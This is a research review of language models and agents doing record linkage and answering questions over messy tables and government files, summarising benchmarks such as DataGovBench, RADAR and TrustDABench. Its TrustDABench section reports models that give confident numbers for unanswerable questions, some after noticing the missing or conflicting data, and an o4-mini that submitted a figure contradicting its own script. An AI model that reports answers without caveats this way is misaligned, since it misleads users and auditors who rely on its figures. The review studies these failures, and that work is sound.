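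A cheaper design runs Fellegi–Sunter on everything and gives the model only the uncertain pairs. Official statisticians are interested in using models for linkage. The International Statistical Institute's *Announcement of Results of 2025 Young Statisticians Prize* (2025) lists Hanan Ather of Statistics Canada as the first-place winner, for a framework for LLM-assisted record linkage.

The standard way to combine a score with a model's answer is Bayesian updating:

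odds after = odds before × P(answer | match) / P(answer | non-match)

This treats the model's answer as one more field, with its own m and u. The pair above has a match probability of 7%, or odds of 0.076. Suppose the model answers "same person" for 90% of true matches and 10% of non-matches. A "same person" answer then multiplies the odds by 9, giving 0.68, or a probability of about 41%. A "different people" answer divides the odds by 9, giving a probability of under 1%.

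Those rates have to hold for pairs that already have this score. The model reads the same surname and birth year that produced the score, so its answer partly repeats old evidence. It is likely to mistake two strangers who share a surname and birth year for the same person. If it answers "same person" for 30% of such pairs instead of 10%, the odds should go up by a factor of 3, and the right probability is 19% rather than 41%.

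Shrestha's error counts allow a rough test of whether the word-overlap rule and GPT-4o-mini miss matches independently, although the data are products and the model is an older one. The rule missed 9.0% of the 1,097 true matches and the model missed 9.8%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about 10 of the same pairs (1,097 × 0.090 × 0.098). Both were wrong on 41 pairs, and at least 40 of these must be true matches, because the model wrongly accepted only about one pair in the whole test. The overlap was therefore about four times what independence predicts.

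When the rule had missed a true match, the model missed it too about 40% of the time. A "no" from the model should therefore have cut the odds that such a pair matched to about two-fifths of their previous value. Using the model's overall miss rate would have cut them to a tenth. Linkage teams can avoid this error by measuring the model's error rates separately for high, medium and low scores, which requires some pairs with known answers in each group.

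They should also not judge the method by how many uncertain pairs it settles, since any large multiplier pushes pairs out of the middle range, even if the model's answers are wrong.

Repeating the question does not help much either. Shrestha ran 200 pairs five times each, and GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer all five times for 99% of them. Taking the majority answer raised F1 only from 0.969 to 0.974. Consistency alone does not show that a model is accurate, because the model can make the same mistake every time.

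### Common names

The u of 0.01 for surnames in the worked example is an average, and u varies widely between surnames. If a fifth of the people in a file have the surname Kim, a person called Kim has about a one in five chance of sharing that surname with another person picked at random. Agreement on Kim should therefore have a weight of log2(0.95/0.2) = 2.25 instead of 6.57. Software that uses the average u for every surname overstates the odds that two records for a Kim match by a factor of 20. Calculating u separately for each surname fixes this, but the analyst has to know to do it.

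Shvadron and colleagues measured how much the ambiguity of names varies between naming traditions. They proposed about 379,000 links between PhD graduates and publications, using name-matching rules that allowed for initials and nicknames. They then used ORCID, a registry where researchers list their own work, to determine which links were correct. Only about 6% were correct for names that a classifier labelled East Asian, but the share was much higher for French and Germanic names.

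The 6% is what an analyst would get by accepting every plausible name match. It is not the error rate of a language model or of the final data. Shvadron and colleagues then trained a classifier in two stages, adding information such as how similar a paper's topic was to the dissertation and whether the graduate's adviser was a co-author. Precision rose to 96.9%, with a recall of 86.1%, and precision stayed high in every ethnic group. The improvement came mostly from the extra information about the person. In administrative files, full dates of birth, addresses or employers can help in the same way.

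Extra information can also mislead. *Beyond coauthorship* (April 2026), a study of transportation researchers, gave two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, 372 borderline pairs of author names, along with paper titles, journals and shared co-authors. The models could answer "same", "different" or "unsure". They gave the same answer for only 42% of pairs, and that answer was usually "unsure".

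Both models matched two author names to the same person with high confidence in seven cases. A manual review found that six of these matches were correct. The seventh wrongly matched Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who have different Korean given names but share co-authors. Seven pairs are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the case shows how two models can agree on a false match because both rely on the same clue, such as shared co-authors. Someone who reads Korean names would probably have noticed the error immediately.

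An average F1 can hide such differences. A tool could score 0.97 overall while making most of its false matches among people with common surnames. Comparing groups therefore requires separate figures for each group's false and missed matches, but the voter comparison gives only overall figures.

Newer models will not necessarily close the gap. Dasanaike separately tested 35 models on guessing voters' race from their name and county, a different task from matching that also depends on knowing what names mean. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, scored slightly below the much older GPT-4o in all four states. Raising its reasoning setting to high lowered its accuracy by another 13 points, largely because it labelled too many people as White.

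### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Fellegi and Sunter's method has two cutoffs. Pairs above the upper one become links, pairs below the lower one do not, and a person checks those in between. Statistical offices call this manual check clerical review. As *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) points out, clerical review also supplies most of the "true" answers used to measure linkage quality. But staff time is expensive, and large linkages produce far more pairs than anyone can read.

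That makes the choice of pairs important. Suppose a linkage has made 10,000 links, of which 500 have middling scores and the rest have high scores. A random sample of 200 will contain about 10 of the middling links, which is too few to learn much about them. If the reviewer instead checks 100 from each group and finds 1 false link among the high scores and 30 among the middling ones, the estimated share of false links overall is:

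0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

The reviewer has to weight the groups like this. Simply counting 31 false links in 200 would suggest an error rate of 15.5%.

Choosing pairs by score works only if the scores are accurate. On the North Carolina voters, Dasanaike found that the probabilities from fastLink and Splink were off by one or two percentage points on average, and fuzzylink's by 7. When names were matched across alphabets, fuzzylink's probabilities were on average 25 points too low. If an office had staff check every pair below 90%, they would therefore review many links that were already correct. A small sample with known answers is enough to rescale the probabilities.

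Dasanaike also gave the review to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which searched the web to check 100 links between names in different languages. Half came from the quarter of links where EnsembleLink was least confident. Claude Code reached no verdict on about a third of the 100. It was right on more than 90% of the rest, and two separate runs agreed on nearly 90% of pairs.

The names came from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and organisations, so the agent could usually find something about them online. There is usually nothing about benefit claimants online, and an office could rarely justify typing their names into a search engine. The agent would then have only the two records and, unlike a clerk, couldn't phone someone.

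### Agents that write the matching code

Almost all of this evidence concerns fixed tools, or models that judge or label pairs one at a time. But an agent given two files usually writes a script that applies one rule to every row, and it may never read more than a few of the pairs. How well it matches then depends on the rule it picks, which could be an exact join, a Splink model, or a string comparison with a cutoff it made up. The results above don't measure which of these an agent would choose.

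*Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026) comes somewhat closer. In its three case studies, GPT-5.2 set up a data pipeline, including labelling the pairs used to train the matcher. The resulting matchers reached an average F1 of 0.937, comparable to matchers trained on human labels. But the researchers had fixed the pipeline's steps beforehand, and they leave refinement by agents to future work.

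In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (November 2026) tested an agent that writes its own matching program. The agent, Claude Opus 5, worked on pairs of product records, 80% of them deliberately difficult. It had up to 15 sessions of 30 minutes each to improve its program, and the researchers scored the result on products it had not seen.

One comparison tested whether general advice about working style affects the code. Ten runs had instructions that favoured bold changes, and ten had instructions that favoured caution. On the matching task, a "bold" run beat a "cautious" run about 80% of the time. This is only suggestive, because neither group differed significantly from runs without such advice and matching was one of six tasks. The advice did not mention matching, so if the effect is real, two people who give an agent the same files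 could get matchers of different quality because of an unrelated line in their instructions.

The agent in that study could also run a scoring program on practice pairs with known answers and see after each change whether its F1 had gone up. This gave it a large advantage over an agent joining raw administrative files, such as payments and a register, which gets no such score. Dasanaike's plain string comparison suggests that a short script could match clean names nearly as well as specialised software, but only with a cutoff chosen on voters whose true matches he already knew. None of these experiments measures how accurately an agent's script links two files of people's names when the agent is not given the answers.

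## Benchmark questions over untidy databases and government files

Some newer benchmarks test the whole task instead of the matching step alone. The agent gets files and a question, and the testers score its output against a hidden reference answer.

Four of these tests use files messy enough to be relevant here. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents the Data Agent Benchmark, whose questions each require data from several databases. *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) takes questions from published studies and gives agents the raw files behind them. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) introduces DataGovBench, which is built from government open data. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses exercises in cleaning and combining tables.

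| Test | What the agent works on | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Agent Benchmark | 104 questions on 17 datasets | 57% | GPT-5.5 |
| KramaBench | 104 questions on about 1,700 files | 50% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| DataGovBench | 211 question sets on government files | 39% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| PrepBench | 306 data-preparation exercises | 55% | GPT-5.1-Codex |

The percentages are not comparable because the questions and scoring rules differ. All four models are older than the strongest models of December 2026, which would probably score higher.

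### Damaging clean databases

The Data Agent Benchmark is based on interviews in which Hasura, a company that sells a data agent, asked business customers in six industries what they wanted to know and how they stored their data. The customers' data was private, so Ma and colleagues damaged public datasets in the ways the customers had described. The first version, from March 2026, had 54 questions on 12 datasets across four database systems. A later revision has 104 questions on 17 datasets, including one on US federal contracts.

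The researchers did the damage in four ways:

- They gave the same identifier a different name or prefix in each table, so that one book is "bid_123" in the list of books and "bref_123" in the reviews.
- They corrupted individual keys with stray spaces, special characters or the kind of letter swaps that scanning produces. In a dataset of customer records, a quarter of the ID fields have extra spaces at the end.
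- They deleted a column and hid its values in free text. A restaurant's location, for example, appears only in the wording of a review, which GPT-4o rewrote to include it.
- They wrote numbers in a variety of text formats.

Because they had the undamaged originals, they could calculate the reference answers from those. Mismatched or damaged keys affect 76 of the 104 questions.

On the revised test, GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. Each dataset came with a file of hints, which might tell the agent that two ID columns refer to the same books despite their different formats. Without the hints, the scores were 58%, 48% and 50%, although some of these extra runs were incomplete. The hints therefore made little difference. In the same runs, all three models scored about 40% on the ten questions about federal contracts, such as how many awards over $1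 million the Department of Defense made to Lockheed Martin.

On 54 of the cheaper questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 60% of single attempts. With five attempts per question, it got at least one right answer for only 75% of the questions. If every question had been equally hard, this would have been 99% (1 − 0.4⁵), so there must be many questions that the model almost never gets right. Even when one of the five answers is right, someone without the reference answer wouldn't know which to believe.

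The reference answers may contain mistakes too. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44% in the March version and 55% in the revision, on 54 questions from the same 12 datasets. Its scores on eight datasets are identical in both versions, while its scores on the other four rose sharply, for example from 40% to 72% on stock prices. A fresh run would probably have changed all 12 scores a little, so it seems more likely that the researchers corrected the reference answers or the scoring for those four. If so, some answers originally marked wrong were right.

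### Wrong answers from working code

Crashes and time-outs were rare in the revised test, and in only one of 1,560 runs did a model give up before trying. Nearly every failure therefore ended with a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 sort a sample of these failures by cause:

- 57% had a sound plan and the right data, but faulty code.
- 31% had a faulty plan.
- 11% used the wrong table or column.

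The shares are approximate because they rest on one model's judgements, but they suggest that agents usually find the right data and then use it incorrectly.

One error of the first sort came from a question about which decade's books have the highest average rating. The year of publication appears only in a text field that also contains details such as the language and the ISBN, the number that identifies a book. The agent searched this text for four-digit numbers beginning with 19 or 20 and kept the smallest. For a book published in 2004, the search also picked up 1932 from part of the ISBN, so the agent counted the book's ratings towards the 1930s.

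A check for impossible years would miss this, because 1932 is a plausible year for a book. The search would also work on most of the rows an analyst might check. A similar error occurred in a cancer dataset, where a search for "MALE" also matched every "FEMALE".

Agents in the March test always used text patterns like these to extract values, even when the patterns could not extract them correctly. All five models scored zero on a set of patent questions, which contain dates such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". The three newer models also scored zero on these questions without hints.

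Some plans would give a wrong answer however well the agent carried them out. One agent loaded only 200 reviews and 500 books for a question about all of them. On the decade question, another agent averaged the ratings for each book and then averaged those averages. Suppose one book has 100 reviews averaging 4.0 and another has a single review of 5.0. The average over all reviews is 4.01, but the average of the two book averages is 4.5.

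Ma and colleagues count the second calculation as wrong. But the question is only which decade has "the highest average rating", and an analyst could reasonably read that either way. A good analyst would ask which average was meant, or state which one they had used. Because the test accepts only one answer, it gives no credit for doing either.

The scores also don't show whether a manager would have noticed the errors. The instructions told agents to return the final answer without "extra text, explanation, or formatting", so an agent with doubts about its join could not mention them there without breaking the instructions. The scoring is also lenient in one respect, because an answer passes if it contains the correct value or list, even if it contains wrong values as well. For example, an agent that lists 15 correct books and five wrong ones gets full marks.

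### Double counting in government files

DataGovBench uses unaltered files from government open-data portals. The tables average about 210,000 rows, and the largest has 11.9 million. More than half of the datasets come with a data dictionary or similar document explaining the columns. Four language models proposed the questions and wrote code to answer them, and human annotators corrected both.

Text answers must match the reference exactly, and a panel of four models judges charts. Over half of the question sets have several parts, and a set counts as correct only if every part is right. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 39.3% of the sets right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on individual parts, getting 53.4% right.

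Hasegawa and colleagues sorted the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash by type. In the largest group, 32.4%, the model had left out a filter that the question implied but did not state. Government tables often list subgroups and their total in the same column. If a table has 480 men, 520 women and a "total" row of 1,000, a script that adds up the whole column reports 2,000 people. This wrong-rows error can occur even when the file has no typing mistakes or missing values.

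Another 23.2% were conversion errors, such as reading a day-first date as month-first or leaving "1,234,567" as text. The model misread the data dictionary in 3.9% of cases and chose the wrong table in 4.3%. Some of the wrong-table errors occurred in datasets with one table per year, where the year each table covered appeared only in the accompanying description.

The researchers also measured how much each part of their agent contributed. A model that saw only the first ten rows of each table got 31.0% of the sets right. Showing it up to 200 rows lowered the score to 27.5%, while replacing the rows with a short summary of each column raised it to 36.0%. Having the agent recheck suspicious results, such as an empty chart, brought the score to 37.9%. Letting it repair code that had crashed added only another 1.4 points, which is consistent with most of the wrong answers coming from code that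 ran without crashing.

DataGovBench also has a task without questions, in which agents look for the main findings in six datasets that came with official reports. The agents often found the right topic, but none of their findings scored 3 or more out of 5 for matching the figures in the report. An agent that reported different but correct figures would have scored just as badly, so the low scores are weak evidence that the agents miscalculated.

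### Raw files from published studies

KramaBench covers six fields, from archaeology to wildfire prevention. For each question, the agent gets all the files for that field (136 for legal questions) and has to work out which ones it needs. One contributor wrote a solution, a second tried to solve the task independently, and a third compared the two.

The best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet running in the open-source agent program smolagents, scored 50%, or 59% when Lai and colleagues gave it only the files it needed. The program mattered as much as the model. GPT-o3 scored 41% in smolagents, where it could go back to the files at any point, but 22% in a simpler set-up that showed it a sample of each file once and then only results and error messages.

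A question about bacteria at a Massachusetts beach shows why it helps to go back to the data. Some measurements were recorded as "M", for missing, and had to be replaced with a monthly median. The simpler set-up produced errors, but the model did not trace them to the "M" values, which might not have been in its sample. Smolagents looked at the data again and handled the "M" values. However, an "M" in a column of numbers is fairly easy to find because it tends to cause an error in the calculation, unlike a numeric code such as 9999.

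Both set-ups failed to count the beaches. The "Beach Name" column combines the beach's name with the sampling point, as in "Cliff Pond (DCR) @ Main", so a beach with several sampling points has several names. A script that counts distinct names runs without an error and returns too many beaches. Inspection records for a business with several entrances or buildings could easily cause the same mistake.

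KramaBench gives partial credit for some numerical answers, using the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + |answer − true value| / |true value|)

The missing-value code described earlier turned a true mean income of 30,000 into 49,400. That answer would score 0.61 under this formula. The version with −1 as the code, which gave about 29,400, would score 0.98. Exact counts get no partial credit, but where the formula applies, a small silent error can lower the score very little.

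All these files are public, and models may have seen them, or the studies based on them, during training. To test for this, Lai and colleagues disguised the data in a fifth of the tasks by replacing real names and numbers with invented ones, such as "La-La Land" for Los Angeles. A correct script would still work on the disguised files. They report scores 12–16% lower than on the original files. Smolagents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 60% to 30%, although on a small set of tasks.

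One possible reason for the drop is that the model remembers the public files. Another is that real place names help it understand a file, which is a legitimate use of knowledge. If memory explains most of the drop, scores on public files overstate how well an agent would do on an office's private records, whereas place names would help with those records too.

The KramaBench scores are from 2025, and newer models do better on at least some of its material. Ma and colleagues adapted ten of its questions for the Data Agent Benchmark, where GPT-5.5 scored 74%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 28%. These figures are not new KramaBench scores, because ten questions are very few and the researchers had moved the data into databases and damaged the keys. Other researchers have since used KramaBench to audit silent failures and to test RADAR, a runtime that checks an agent's data operations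 while the agent works.

### When the request is unclear

Lai and colleagues also found that, in their simpler set-up, 24% of all tasks with GPT-o3 and 43% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet went wrong because the model did not ask for clarification. The researchers believed an expert could have worked out the answers from the files.

PrepBench measures the effect of unclear requests directly. Its tasks come from Preppin' Data, a weekly series of exercises for people learning to use a data-preparation program. The agent must turn raw tables into a finished one. The scorer aligns the finished table's rows with those of a reference table and checks every remaining value, allowing for small differences such as date formats and spaces. A single wrong value fails the task, so unlike the other tests, PrepBench catches errors that would not affect a headline figure.

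The requests leave many choices open. One might say to remove duplicate attendees without saying which record to keep. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex the same files under three conditions:

| Request | Correct tables |
|---|---|
| Original wording, no questions allowed | about 30% |
| Original wording, with questions to a simulated user | 54.9% |
| Rewritten to remove the ambiguity | 85.3% |

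Most of the failures under the original wording therefore came from wrong guesses about what the user wanted, not from an inability to write the code. The 85.3% is probably too high for GPT-5.1-Codex, because the researchers normally accepted a rewritten request once that model had produced the right table from it, and inspected the request by hand only if the model failed. With the same rewritten requests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.3%.

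The agents were least reliable at asking for clarification when a request did not say which fields should join two tables. They tended to treat their own choice as what the user meant. This weakness matters because a bad join affects every later step. They were most reliable at asking about group measures, such as whether an average should be weighted.

Only 112 of PrepBench's 306 tasks have irregular input tables. About 23 contain different spellings of the same name, and about 37 mark missing values inconsistently. PrepBench also excludes tasks that require an agent to infer missing values or correct outdated ones. Letting GPT-5.1-Codex scan the full tables before writing its code raised its score by 10 points, but most other models gained little, and GPT-4o lost 5 points.

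A study tested whether 16 people with experience in data preparation could spot bad results by reading the code. They judged six solutions, four of which were wrong. They were right 72.9% of the time when they saw code and 85.4% of the time when they saw the same steps as a series of labelled cards. Calling every solution wrong would have given 67% accuracy.

### How close this is to administrative work

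In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (January 2026), Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues reviewed more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks. They looked for tests that break a realistic process into connected tasks, use work that public bodies actually do, and report both cost and fairness. No benchmark met all these criteria. They found that 77.6% of the papers reported neither cost nor fairness, and only one reported both.

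A language model did most of the review's labelling, and it agreed poorly with human experts on whether a test followed a connected process. It labelled 27% of the papers in the comparison as meeting this criterion, against 9% for the experts, so the review is less likely to have overlooked a test that does. The model applied a stricter standard than the experts for relevance to the public sector, so the review may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The main finding probably still holds, because so few papers report fairness.

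DataGovBench's files come closest to meeting these criteria. But language models wrote its questions, and it includes only datasets that had a description and at least one file that pandas could load. It also excludes tables with five or more blank columns. An agent in a benefits office would have to deal with the kinds of files that were excluded. The Data Agent Benchmark includes federal contracts, but the flaws in its data are modelled on problems at private companies. KramaBench takes its questions from real studies, mostly scientific ones, and PrepBench takes its questions from training exercises.

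The Data Agent Benchmark and PrepBench both report cost, and GPT-5.5 cost roughly a dollar per attempt on the former. None of the four tests reports whether errors fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. A join that loses people who changed their surname on marriage counts as one wrong answer, the same as a join that loses people at random, or as no error if the total still happens to be right.

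Rystrøm and colleagues want connected tasks because researchers who study past failures, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, often blame too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. In an office, those steps include finding out what a code means, asking the payments team why a row appears twice, and correcting the figure after someone complains. The agents in these four tests could consult at most a written description of the data or a simulated user.

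## Defects planted in tables on purpose

When an agent wrongly answers a question about a messy file, the cause may be the defects in the file or the difficulty of the question itself. Researchers can separate the two by planting the defects themselves. They ask a model a question about a table whose answer they already know, damage the table in one controlled way, and ask again. If the model answers correctly the first time and wrongly the second, the damage is the likely cause.

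### Five kinds of damage

The RADAR benchmark, from June 2025, has 53 questions about real tables on subjects such as taxi trips, nurses' pay and traffic violations. Data scientists first cleaned the tables by hand. Gu and colleagues then damaged copies of them in five ways:

- Missing data: a cell that held a value is now blank.
- Bad values: a cell holds an obvious error or a placeholder, such as −1, 9999 or "TEST". Missing-value codes belong here.
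- Outliers: a number is implausibly extreme, such as a taxi fare of $10,000 for a short ride.
- Inconsistent formatting: one column contains "22 lbs", "22 pounds" and "weight = 22".
- Inconsistent logic: two cells contradict each other, as when a taxi trip ends before it starts.

The damage affects at most 10% of the rows, but a script that ignores it will get the wrong answer or crash. The model should recover the true value if the rest of the table allows it, for instance by recalculating a missing body mass index from height and weight. Otherwise it should drop the row.

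These are the percentages of correct answers from three models that could run code:

| Model | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 51 | 55 | 83 | 79 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | 55 | 65 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 74 | 30 |

o4-mini answered every question correctly on the clean tables, so its errors on the damaged ones are almost certainly due to the damage. Even with code, none of the nine models tested got more than 55% right on tables with bad values. Yet the instructions had listed all five kinds of defect and given −1 and 9999 as examples, which is more help than most people would think to give.

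A decimal answer counts as correct only if it is within one unit of the last decimal place, so the scores measure how often the damage changed an answer but not by how much.

Most models with code were better at dropping rows than at recovering values. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 67% of the tables where it had to drop rows and 31% of those where it had to work out the correct value from other cells. Dropping incomplete rows takes one standard line of code, while recovering a value requires noticing how the columns relate.

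Some models also cleaned data that was already clean. One question asked for the average speed of a moving object from a table with no defects. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a script that removed unusually high and low speeds as outliers, so its average was wrong. A prompt that lists possible defects may encourage unnecessary cleaning.

In another case, o4-mini's script correctly calculated the average number of nurses employed per state as 52,786, but the model then worked the figure out again in its own reasoning and submitted 51,738. Someone who checked only the script would not have found this error.

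### Larger tables

Gu and colleagues also varied the size of the tables from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Models that had to answer without code got worse as the tables grew, and at 16,000 tokens they got almost nothing right. They tended to work through the table row by row, so each extra row was another chance to make a mistake. Models with code did about equally well at every size.

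That stability may not extend to an office's files. Even the models that could run code had the whole table in their prompt, so they could read every damaged cell. A payments file with 200,000 rows would not fit in a prompt, so an agent would see only the rows it printed.

### Newer models on the same tables

In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on RADAR tables in August and September 2026. Reviewers first recorded which cells were wrong in 154 damaged tables, whether those cells affected the answer, and how to repair them. Each model then answered the same questions from three versions of each table: the damaged one, a copy with the relevant errors marked, and a copy with the repairs made.

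| Model, with code | Damaged | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |

The models answered nearly everything correctly from the repaired tables, so they could clearly do the calculations. Marking the errors raised the scores by about 10 points, which could be chance. Even with the errors marked, the models got many of the repairs wrong, although their instructions were to correct a value if the table supported a replacement and otherwise to leave out the row.

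The markers themselves may have caused some of the errors. Each marker wrapped a cell's value in extra text, which a script had to remove before using the number. Running out of turns also counted as a wrong answer, though it would not be a silent error.

Stronger models than these existed in December 2026, so the results are not an upper limit, but they show that the weakness persisted after the 2025 models. Missing-value codes and similar placeholders remained particularly hard. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen Plus a list of suspected errors, gathered from five separate readings of each table, and detailed instructions for handling them. It then answered 49 of 53 questions correctly on clean tables but only 25 of 53 on tables with bad values.

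How a file is sorted can affect whether a model finds the errors in it. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved the damaged rows without changing their contents. When GPT-5 Mini read the tables without code, it found all the relevant damaged rows 44% of the time if they were near the top and 61% of the time if they were near the bottom. Scattering the rows also made them harder to find. Qwen Plus found all of them 72% of the time when they were together and 56% when they were spread out. Using code shrank both effects enough that they could be due to chance.

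RADAR's correct answers leave out rows that can't be recovered. As the earlier example of full-time and part-time workers showed, dropping rows is safe only if the reason the data is missing is unrelated to the result. An agent that declined to give an average because too many incomes were missing would be marked wrong.

### Changes that matter and changes that do not

A benchmark from August 2026 does give credit for declining to answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, started from questions about spreadsheets and CSV files in two existing benchmarks and changed the files in 19 ways. Seven of the changes make a question unanswerable:

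| Change | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a needed column, or ask about one that does not exist | 396 | A staff evaluation file loses its total score |
| Blank out needed values | 282 | One supplier's sales amount is empty |
| Give two different columns the same header | 208 | Two columns are called "Total Score" |
| Add a record that contradicts another | 148 | One batch of products has two quantities |
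| Remove data needed only at a later step | 121 | The denominator of a completion rate is gone |
| Remove a whole file | 32 | Only one of two lists to compare is left |
| Remove structure that gives values their meaning | 18 | Monthly sheets become one sheet with no months |

The other 12 leave the correct answer unchanged. Nine of them present the same data differently:

- putting the rows in a different order
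- putting the columns in a different order
- replacing a header with a synonym
- writing values in another format, such as a percentage instead of a decimal
- converting units and updating the label
- switching between one column per year and one row per year
- splitting a file into tables that the model has to join
- rearranging spreadsheet headers into several levels
- moving records between sheets

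The other three add a column with a similar name, a group of related columns the question does not need, or rows marked as not being real records.

Language models chose and made the changes, and another model checked them. Human experts then voted on whether each case was valid and kept only those with at least 90% of votes in favour. This left 2,340 cases, of which 1,205 are unanswerable.

### Two scores

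Shi and colleagues score each response to an unanswerable question as follows:

- 1 if the model declines to answer or asks for clarification, gives the right reason, and offers no concrete result
- 0.5 if it recognises the problem but still gives a speculative or substitute answer
- 0 if it answers without a valid refusal, gives the wrong reason, or returns nothing usable

The refusal score is the average over all cases, with a full refusal counted as 1 and a partial refusal as 0.5. On one of the two question sets, GPT-5.5 fully refused 12.99% of the time and partly refused 20.46% of the time, so it scored 12.99 + 0.5 × 20.46 = 23.22%. It scored 25.19% on the other set, for an average of 24.21%.

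For the harmless changes, the breakage rate measures how often a change turns a right answer into a wrong one:

breakage rate = Σ c(1 − a) / Σ c

The sums run over all the altered versions of all the questions. The value c is 1 if the model answered the original question correctly, and a is 1 if it answered the altered version correctly; otherwise each is 0. Questions the model originally got wrong therefore don't count towards the rate. If a model answers eight original questions correctly, each has two altered versions, and the model gets 2 of those 16 wrong, its breakage rate is 12.5%.

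| Model | Refusal score (higher is better) | Breakage rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.21% | 13.23% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.92% | 11.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.58% | 9.10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.16% | 13.17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.10% | 10.56% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.50% | 36.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.98% | 12.04% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.04% | 16.79% |

Most of the models handled rearranged data fairly well, but all of them answered most of the questions that had no supportable answer. GPT-5.5 was the best at refusing those questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest breakage rate.

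The breakage rates probably overstate the harm somewhat, because a model that answers correctly once may fail on a second attempt with an unchanged table, and the formula counts such failures as breakage. But these chance failures should be equally common for every kind of change, so they probably don't explain why the changes that Shi and colleagues rated hardest broke answers 2.82 times as often as the simplest ones, such as reordering rows.

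Of the harmless changes, the most damaging for all eight models was adding rows labelled as something other than real records, such as totals, samples or check entries. A script that averages the whole column includes these rows unless the model uses the label to filter them out. The "total" rows in government tables, described earlier, cause the same error. Moving records between sheets was the second most damaging change for seven of the eight models.

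### Deleted evidence and conflicting evidence

Refusal scores depended heavily on what made a question unanswerable. Across the eight models, they averaged 16.49% when the change deleted evidence and 0.46% when it created a conflict between two records or between two columns with the same header. With 356 conflict cases per model, 0.46% is equivalent to about 13 full refusals in 2,848 attempts.

One of the conflict cases uses a quality ledger for range hoods, the extractor fans above kitchen stoves. The task is to find how many range hoods the company launched. The original ledger has 40 records, with quantities that add up to 1,151. One record gives a quantity of 43 for the hood model A-Model-1, along with a range of barcodes. Shi and colleagues added a 41st record that matches it in every field, including the barcodes, except that the quantity is 25.

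Both records describe the same units, so at most one of the quantities can be right. The total is 1,151 if that quantity is 43 and 1,133 if it is 25. Claude Sonnet 5 added up the whole column and gave no caveat with its total of 1,176, which is wrong in either case.

A standard check for duplicates would have missed these two rows, because it looks for rows that are identical in every column and these differ in quantity. The model would have had to check whether any barcode range appeared twice. In a benefits office, the equivalent is one claim listed twice with different payment amounts.

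GPT-5.5 did detect the conflict in another case. The task was to calculate the average performance score of contract staff and the share of high performers, and the file had two columns called "Total Score". GPT-5.5 compared them and found that they differed in 399 rows. When pandas loads two columns with the same name, it adds ".1" to the second, and GPT-5.5 chose the column without the suffix because its name matched the wording of the task exactly. It reported that 58.48% of staff were high performers, while the other column gives 69.79%.

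A model sometimes gave an answer even when the data it needed was obviously missing. One question asked how many people appeared in both of two personnel lists, and the correct answer was 30. After Shi and colleagues removed one list, Qwen3.6 27B detected that the file was missing but still answered 0. An auditor checking benefit claimants against a payroll would read that answer as evidence that no claimant was on the payroll.

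### Continuing because the code runs

Shi and colleagues attribute these failures to what they call "path-following bias". Once a model has found a series of steps that runs, it tends to keep calculating without going back to check whether the data support those steps. In the range hood case, adding up the column was a reasonable plan and the code worked, so nothing prompted the model to recheck the records.

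The gap between deleted and conflicting evidence fits this account. A script that uses a deleted column crashes with an error that shows the model something is missing, while a script that sums two contradictory records runs normally. Blank values fall in between, because pandas skips them without an error but they show up when a model counts the valid entries. The refusal scores follow the same order, lowest for conflicts, higher for blanks and highest for deleted columns.

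But a model may also detect a problem, infer that the user wants a number anyway, and give one. That would explain GPT-5.5's choice between the two score columns and Qwen3.6 27B's answer of 0 better than a failure to check would. More checks would help a model that does not look for conflicts, but one that finds them and answers anyway needs to be told that it can stop without answering.

Shi and colleagues also break down the failures by stage, such as checking values or checking consistency. This breakdown adds little support for their account, because they assigned each failure to a stage based on the change they had made to the file. For example, removing a column was the most common change, so the stage matched to it has the largest share of failures.

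### How much the refusal score can show

The low refusal scores could partly reflect how the models interpreted the task. Shi and colleagues publish the prompts they used to build the cases, but not the one they gave the models under test. If that prompt asked for an answer and did not mention declining, some models may have treated a best guess as the expected response. The researchers report, without giving figures, that a warning in the prompt about such changes significantly raised refusal scores, especially for stronger models, but that the scores stayed low.

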